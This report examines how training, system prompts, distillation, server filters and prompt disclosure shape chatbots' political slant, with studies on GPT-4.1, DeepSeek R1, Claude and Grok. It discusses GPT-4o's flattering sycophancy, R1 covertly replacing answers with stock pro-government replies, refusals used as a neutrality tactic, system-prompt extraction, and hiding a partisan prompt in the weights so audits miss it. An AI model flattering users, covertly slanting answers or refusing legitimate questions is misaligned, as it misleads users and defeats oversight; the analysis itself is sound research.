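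Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that fine-tuning data need not look political to bias a model. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. The answers were factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned models on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. The table shows the average shifts, converted to a 100-point scale.

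| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Academic economics, right-leaning | 200 | 18.6 points right |
| Academic economics, left-leaning | 200 | 16.8 points left |
| Business and finance advice, right-leaning | 62 | 13.5 points right |
| Business and finance advice, left-leaning | 62 | 13.1 points left |
| Workplace advice that stresses systemic causes | 50 | 15.2 points left |

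A company that wanted only a consistent style of workplace advice could therefore change what its chatbot tells users about crime. Judge models from three companies, one of them OpenAI again, gave almost the same pattern of scores. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. Gemma 3 12B shifted less, by 4 points to the right and 9 to the left. GPT-4.1 also shifted little on a set of public opinion questions, where its partisan score went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

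Graham and colleagues say the spread occurs because the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers, then answers everything as that person. The training probably also weakened the model's general caution, since the model with right-leaning economics training became more extreme in both directions. Its extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that invited extreme right-wing views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that invited extreme left-wing views, where a consistent conservative shouldn't have become more extreme. Word association may also have contributed to the spread, because models with right-leaning training chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" somewhat more often in questions about physical directions.

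Fine-tuning can also change a model's political scores when the training data isn't political. Kamal and colleagues found significant changes on the Political Compass Test about as often after training on control data as after training on the data of interest. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) expected a model trained to prefer coastal teams to become liberal and one trained to prefer Southern teams to become conservative. Both models' political answers changed a great deal, but usually in similar ways and with no clear direction. Researchers who don't use a control group may therefore attribute a shift to the political content of their data when any fine-tuning would have caused it.

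Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* that developers' routine training of a model to follow instructions can also change the direction of its political bias. Rozado's results seem to support this, but he calls the comparison inconclusive. The 24 chat models he tested mostly leaned left and the five models without such training scored near the centre, but those five often answered incoherently, and random answers also score near the centre.

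### Direct comparisons with prompts

Few studies compare prompting and fine-tuning on the same model with the same test. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers both methods and 50 behaviours, but it used GPT-4 for the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B for fine-tuning, so differences between the models could explain the results.

The best comparison is by Graham and colleagues, who put five questions and answers from the fine-tuning data into the system prompt of the original GPT-4.1 as examples of how to respond, and repeated this with five different selections. On new economics questions, the examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, fine-tuning moved the answers further, especially towards extreme views. The examples usually moved those answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, so a deployer could use them to preview how the bias would spread before paying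 for training.

However, the prompt contained only five examples, while fine-tuning made four passes over 200. All 200 would fit in GPT-4.1's context, and without testing a prompt that includes them, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from changing the weights and how much from using 40 times as many examples.

The kind of prompt also matters. When Graham and colleagues replaced the examples with a description such as "You are an economist", the model's tone changed strongly, but its ideology changed less coherently. A separate check used a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to claim consciousness. That model averaged 31.5% on the measure, compared with 27.4% for the example prompt and 82.3% for a persona prompt, so fine-tuning is not always the stronger method. The evidence suggests that fine-tuning's effects spread further from the training topic, but it comes mainly from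 one study.

### How training sets the strength of a prompt

The same system prompt can bias two models by different amounts, because training determines how closely each one follows it. Developers train models to prioritise instructions from the developer, then the deployer, then the user. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising it.

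*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train a model to handle conflicting instructions. The researchers paired system prompts with user messages and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the messages to conflict with the system prompt. The model being trained had to work out which instruction took priority before it answered. The researchers rewarded it for getting this right, and reinforcement learning made the rewarded behaviour more common. The other half of the messages contained no conflict, so the model also practised following users normally.

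In tests, models have often failed to follow the system prompt when the user's message conflicted with it. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested conflicts such as a request for a concise email against a request for a detailed one. GPT-4o obeyed the system prompt in 40.8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 45.8%, Llama 70B in 16.4% and Llama 8B in 10.1%. These are older models, and a demand about length is simpler than a political viewpoint, so we can't infer from these rates how often a current chatbot would abandon a slanted prompt. *IHEval* (2025) extends such tests to earlier conversation and the output of tools such as web search, although *IH-Benchmark* points out that the tool outputs in *IHEval* are written in advance.

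Better hierarchy training would have mixed effects on bias. A model instructed to stay neutral would be more likely to do so when a user pushes for agreement, and less likely to obey commands on web pages. But a model would also be more likely to keep following a partisan deployer's prompt when a user asks for both sides.

Kim and colleagues' retriever tests showed that models also differ in how much they trust the claims in a passage, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change that level of trust. Bias from the context therefore depends partly on the model's weights.

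Training may also hide a political leaning without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares how a base model and a version trained to follow instructions answer when their internal activity is pushed in a partisan direction. On political prompts, the base model's text became partisan, but the trained version's text stayed balanced. This difference in the text suggests that training changed how political associations affect the answer. The paper also reports that an internal partisan score moved equally in both models, but that result adds little because the score depends only on the size and direction of the push.

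### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation turns a bias in the context into a bias in the weights. A developer runs a model with a prompt and records the probabilities of its answers. The developer then trains a copy to give the same probabilities without the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* gives the quantity that this training minimises as

L(w) = D( p₀(answer | prompt) ‖ p_w(answer) )

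where p₀ is the original model, p_w is the copy, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the minimum wage example, the employer's prompt made the model begin with job losses 70% of the time instead of 40%. Before training, the copy has no prompt and still gives 40%, so D = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. Training lowers this number, and it reaches zero when the copy begins with job losses 70% of the time without any prompt.

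Distillation trains a model to behave as though it had just read the prompt, whereas fine-tuning on the prompt's text makes the model more likely to write similar text. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a model practised addition with instructions to reason step by step, then learned to give the answer without those instructions. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the model being trained writes its own answers without the prompt and learns to make them more like what the prompted model would have written. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) presents a quicker method, which converts each new text into a small set of weight changes without a full training run.

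These papers deal with general helpfulness, instructions and knowledge, but the formula does not depend on the subject. A developer could distil a partisan prompt in the same way and then delete it. The published system prompt would contain nothing partisan, and an auditor who compared answers with and without it would find no political effect. Comparing the new model with an older version could still reveal the change, though not its cause.

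### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI used both kinds of fix within two days when an update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. In one reply that Willison reproduces, the chatbot called part of a plan to sell excrement "pure genius". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Date | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the updated GPT-4o |
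| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday, April 27, late evening | Edited the system prompt to reduce the problem |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI mainly blamed training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they generally did. Its tests before release had looked good, partly because none of them measured sycophancy.

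The prompt may have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the fix and found differences that could explain the flattery. The earlier prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't confirmed removing that instruction as part of the fix, though he chose to believe it had. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both its training and its system prompts.

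OpenAI says Sunday's prompt edit reduced much of the harm. This doesn't show that the old prompt caused the harm, because a prompt can suppress behavior that came from training. Separating the causes would require testing both the old and new models with each of the two prompts. OpenAI had everything it needed for that test but published no such results. Its decision to replace the model suggests that it didn't consider the prompt edit sufficient. xAI took a similar view of Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, editing the prompt while promising a fix to the model.

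### DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights

Outsiders could investigate DeepSeek's R1 more thoroughly because the Chinese company released the model's weights in January 2025. Users of its app had found that R1 avoided questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that the app has filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor questions and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a reply. These filters are separate from both the context and the weights, and they don't come with the downloaded model.

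In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that the downloadable R1 model also censored its answers, so the app's filters can't fully explain the censorship. They looked for what they call local censorship, where R1 avoids a question that other companies' models answer. They needed this comparison because an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics contained many harmful requests. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had also refused about 83% of them.

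The researchers therefore built a new set of questions. They identified sensitive subjects from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, then collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped any question that one of three other models flagged as unsafe, and from the rest kept only those that R1 censored, about 10,030 questions. This number shows how wide the range of censored questions is, but it does not measure how often R1 censors its answers, because the researchers discarded the questions it answered normally.

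Outright refusals made up only 2.7% of the censored answers. In the other 97.3%, R1 gave a stock reply favourable to China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. In both kinds of answer, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes first. Deliberate fine-tuning is a more likely cause than one-sided pre-training text, which could explain a pro-government opinion but doesn't easily explain the missing reasoning. The answers alone can't prove that fine-tuning was the cause.

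Independent groups have since edited R1's weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes versions that answer politically sensitive questions and keep most of the original's performance on standard tests. Anyone who runs the downloaded model can make such changes, but people who use DeepSeek's app get the weights, prompt and filters the company chooses.

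## Neutrality instructions, better sources and disclosure

A company can reduce bias in a chatbot's answers without changing the model's weights. The easiest way is to ask for neutrality in the system prompt. The company can also give the model better sources, or publish its instructions so that outsiders can check them for slant.

### Asking the model to be neutral

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested a simple prompt requesting neutrality as part of their survey of perceived slant, which collected 180,126 evaluations of answers on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the prompt reduced the left-leaning slant that people perceived, particularly among Republicans, and users reported being more satisfied. The lab calls the reduction significant, but in a sample this large even a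 small change can be statistically significant.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) gives examples of the answers people judged. A model from Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people rated its answer left-leaning. A Google model with the neutrality prompt presented strong arguments from both sides and noted that American states remain divided. Answers written with the prompt more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". People trusted these answers more and considered them higher in quality.

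Those words are also a reason for caution, because a model could seem more neutral by calling the minimum wage a complex issue and still report only the studies that found job losses. Readers who didn't know about the other studies wouldn't notice that they were missing. Hall told Harrison that an answer users consider neutral may not be factually correct, and that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo.

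Neutral answers may at least be popular. In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall writes that Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers most. He also cites research suggesting that people prefer personalised chatbots that share their politics, even though such chatbots leave them less informed. People's ratings of a single answer may not predict which chatbot they keep using.

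Experiments that examined the answers rather than people's impressions found weaker benefits. Lai and colleagues' neutrality instruction removed biased facts but also useful detail. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that telling models to avoid bias did little to change which news outlets they preferred.

The same instruction can also work differently in two models from one company. In November 2025 Anthropic added a request to Claude's system prompt to represent multiple perspectives where there is no consensus. It reported that the prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof. With that prompt, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Grok 4, with xAI's prompt, did so in 34%. Anthropic also trains Claude to answer without being identifiable as liberal or conservative, so the prompt isn't the only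 source of its neutrality.

Some chatbots stay neutral by not answering. Fisher (2025) lists refusal as one way to approximate neutrality, along with avoiding the political part of a question and presenting several reasonable views. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor. Most of the others chose an option after one or two reminders. Yet Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's test, probably because most of those requests were for arguments and analysis, while the quizzes were about the model's preferences. Users lose little when a chatbot declines to state a preference, but refusing to explain the arguments over the minimum wage would make it less useful without making it fairer.

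### How Claude's political instructions changed in 2026

Anthropic's published prompts show how much detail a neutrality instruction can require. The table compares three versions of the Claude Opus 5 prompt, taken from the French and Indonesian editions of Anthropic's prompt archive, *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Date | Main political instructions added or already present |
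|---|---|
| July 24 | Present the best case for a position when asked, then opposing views; be cautious about sharing opinions on contested topics |
| October 30 | Treat all candidates and parties alike; leave out critics' and supporters' arguments unless the user asks for an evaluation |
| November 9 | Help voters compare the options with their priorities; name a matching candidate if useful, but not a party; don't fill in a ballot |

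The October version appeared four days before the midterm elections, and the detailed rules on helping voters came six days after. The archive shows the wording of each version but not how it affected the answers.

These rules combine two ideas of neutrality. Claude should add opposing views to a persuasive essay that a user requests, but when a user asks where a candidate stands, it should describe the candidate's positions and record without volunteering arguments. For example, a voter who asks about a candidate's plan to raise the minimum wage should get the plan without economists' objections, while one who asks whether the plan is a good idea should get arguments from both sides. This keeps Claude from inserting criticism of one party, but it may also favour plans whose drawbacks aren't obvious.

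The later versions also address stored details. In October, Anthropic told Claude not to answer a voting question by pointing users to the candidate associated with their party, ideology or other characteristic. In November, it changed the wording to rule out answering from such a characteristic "alone" and to treat a voter's views, priorities and trusted voices as useful context. That distinction is sensible for someone who says she cares most about rent, but it is harder to maintain for trusted voices, because a list of favourite commentators can reveal a person's party almost as clearly as naming it would.

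Under the prompt, Claude should also keep its answers and caveats brief. If a user asks for a critique of a politician, Claude should answer fully, then give the strongest arguments on the other side "in a few sentences". An answer that follows this instruction can still give most of its space to one side.

xAI took a different approach with Grok in July 2025, when it instructed the model to assume that the media are biased. That instruction favours or disfavours particular sources, while Anthropic's rules concern how Claude treats each side. Because xAI's public record stops in November 2025, outsiders can't compare the two companies' current wording. Anthropic's rules also apply only to its own apps. Companies that use Claude through the API can configure it to reflect their own values, as long as they comply with Anthropic's usage policy.

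### Giving the model fact-checks to read

Neutral instructions can't supply facts that are missing from the context. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested whether better sources could. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek political claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that it lacked enough information.

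For the curated condition, GPT-3.5 summarised 24,451 PolitiFact articles. An embedding search then found the three, six or nine summaries closest to each claim to add to the model's context. Other conditions used the model alone, a version that reasons before answering, or a version with web search. The main results cover 6,137 claims.

The researchers scored each label with F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's uses of a label were correct) and recall (how many of the claims that deserved the label received it):

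F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model labels 100 claims "False" and is correct on 60 of them, while PolitiFact labelled 120 claims "False". Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.50, and F1 is about 0.55. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six labels, and a perfect score is 1. Without reasoning, search or summaries, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3.

| Change to the set-up | Change in macro F1 |
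|---|---|
| Reasoning | +0.06 on average where scores rose; −0.03 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini | +0.35 |
| Web search, GPT-4o | +0.50 |
| Curated summaries, standard models | +0.26 to +0.66 |
| Curated summaries added to web search, GPT-4o mini | +0.24 |
| Curated summaries added to web search, GPT-4o | +0.16 |

The best score was 0.90, for GPT-4o with nine summaries. The paper reports an average improvement of 233% from curated context, partly because the starting scores were low. Web search helped GPT-4o a great deal. The abstract calls the benefit of search moderate, which describes the average better than it describes GPT-4o. Gemini's search versions scored lower than its standard ones and hardly ever cited a page.

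However, the test was unusually favourable to curated sources. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six for 98% of claims, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its label. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their access to information rather than their reasoning, but testing that would require summaries without the verdict. The experiment does show that most of these models can use a reliable answer when a retriever supplies one.

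A chatbot would often lack such an answer. Most of the claims were old enough that PolitiFact had checked them long before the test, but a rumour that is only hours old has no fact-check to retrieve. Curated databases are therefore weakest in the data voids where false stories are most successful. NPR's test of chatbots on foreign propaganda had the same limitation, since NewsGuard had already fact-checked every claim in it.

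Good sources help only if the chatbot looks for them. For the 2026 midterms, Anthropic used more than 600 versions of questions about candidates, voting procedures and polls to test whether Claude searched the web for current information. The test did not check whether Claude then picked reliable pages.

### Choosing and labelling sources

Someone has to decide which sources count as reliable. DeVerna and colleagues measured correctness by agreement with PolitiFact, so a model that disagreed with PolitiFact for good reason lost points. They also found that the GPT search models tended to cite credible sources with left-leaning audiences. PolitiFact, the most cited source, scored −0.3 on the audience scale that Yang used for news citations. That is left of the midpoint, but Yang classed such a score as centrist, so whether a curated list looks biased depends partly on which scores its critics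 count as centrist.

A company can also curate sources to promote a viewpoint. In February 2025, xAI's instructions kept Grok from using sources that called Musk and Trump spreaders of misinformation. VentureBeat saw clear evidence of bias in the prompt. Technically, that filter resembled one that excludes propaganda sites. The two differed in why the sources were chosen, which users can't judge without seeing the list and the criteria.

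A partisan source list does not always produce partisan answers. Brookings tested Truth Search, the Perplexity-powered chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. The chatbot cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet scored left of centre on both political quizzes. When asked about public broadcasting, it cited only one article on broadcasting. The others covered subjects such as education and the Chinese Communist Party, so they probably had little influence on the answer. By contrast, Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab had apparently fine-tuned to be conservative, gave conservative answers to almost every question.

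Reliability labels, such as those NewsGuard's browser extension adds to ChatGPT and Gemini, inform the reader without changing which sources the model uses. A label added after the model has written its answer cannot change that answer. It could help a reader recognise a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon if someone had rated the site in the five weeks before ChatGPT began citing it. But a rating describes a whole site, and a reliable newspaper can publish a wrong article that a chatbot then summarises badly.

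More information does not necessarily improve readers' judgement either. DeVerna and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks made people worse at judging headlines. That experiment tested fact-checks rather than source ratings, so it doesn't show whether labels work. But it is a reason to test whether labels help readers separate true claims from false ones, instead of only asking whether readers like them.

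### Which instructions the public can read

According to Willison, Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing its chat prompts in April 2026, and its archive goes back to July 2024. Each model has its own page of dated revisions, which Willison has turned into a history that shows every change word by word. He uses one of OpenAI's models to summarise the changes because Claude's system prompt might affect how it assesses its own instructions.

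Even this archive is incomplete. It leaves out the blocks of text that the software adds for particular features, and the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work. The published prompt names six reminders or warnings that Anthropic may insert during a conversation, such as an "ethics_reminder", but doesn't include their contents. Safeguards also send some questions meant for Claude Fable to Opus 5 instead, so knowing the selected model's prompt isn't always enough.

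xAI's record had a different weakness. After the antisemitic replies of July 2025, Willison recommended that the company update its public repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, since its manual process had missed a line that xAI itself blamed. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, but that is not the text a model receives in ChatGPT.

Outsiders can see even less of deployers' additions, stored user details, search ranking and any filters outside the model. For example, even if the main system prompt had been published, participants in the Princeton audit would not have known which stored details had shifted the answers they received.

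### US rules for government chatbots

The US government has addressed some of these gaps for the models it buys. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires such models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user". The second exception seems to allow a slant that the vendor discloses, though the order does not require vendors to publish their prompts.

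*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is the December 2025 guidance from the head of the Office of Management and Budget on how agencies must apply the order. It requires agencies to request from every language model vendor an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, resources for users, and a way to report biased answers, but the list does not include system prompts.

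An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about system prompts, content filters, bias tests, features that show sources, and changes to comply with foreign regulations, such as the European Union's. If the vendor is not the developer, the agency may ask what the vendor has added, including its own prompts and fine-tuning. The answers could reveal the layers that Neumann and colleagues found no single party could see. But a reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share, and the documents go only to the agency.

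Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own mandatory rules in a May 8 letter. New contracts must address truthfulness and neutrality. The budget office advises agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, which would help them terminate a contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

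Lawfare criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for exempting existing contracts. The first criticism is well founded. The guidance suggests comparing a model's answers to politically opposed requests as a possible test, but it sets no passing score and requires no outside auditor. The second criticism is somewhat too strong. Under the guidance, agencies should change existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them, though a contract without such an option could still run to its end unchanged.

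### Arguments over disclosure

The best argument for publishing prompts is that it lets outsiders test the product people use. Anthropic could run Grok and Llama with their own system prompts in its comparison of six models because those prompts were public. Dated prompts also let researchers repeat old questions with old instructions, as the *New York Times* did with Grok. An xAI engineer argued more simply that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

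Companies can reasonably withhold some instructions for security. Someone who knows exactly how a filter recognises a request for malicious code can look for wording that gets past the filter. This argument is much weaker for political instructions, since learning that Claude should treat candidates alike gives a user little power to do harm. Determined users often extract hidden prompts anyway. A company could publish its political instructions and keep the details of its security filters private.

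Disclosure is harder for search ranking because a full description of the rules would help others design their pages for chatbots, as the operators of the lookalike news sites that NPR investigated had already done. Independent auditors could examine the rules confidentially, but users would then have to trust the auditors.

Companies may also regard prompts as trade secrets because competitors could copy wording that took months to refine. The budget office recognizes a similar concern and advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. Prompts are less valuable than weights, though, and Anthropic has published its prompts for more than two years and remains a leading AI company.

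The most serious objection is that officials can use disclosure to apply political pressure for changes as well as to detect bias. Brookings points out that Trump's order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. A model that accurately summarised research on discrimination could therefore attract complaints. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall warned that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to keep its demand for neutrality from becoming censorship.

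Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to separate a commercial decision from a political one. Fortune (2025) reported the company's rewritten neutrality prompt while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was defending the company against what he called "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims". The timing doesn't prove that political pressure caused the rewrite, and Anthropic had trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Keeping prompts secret would not remove such pressure, since officials could still make demands in private, and users would be unable to compare the prompt before and after.
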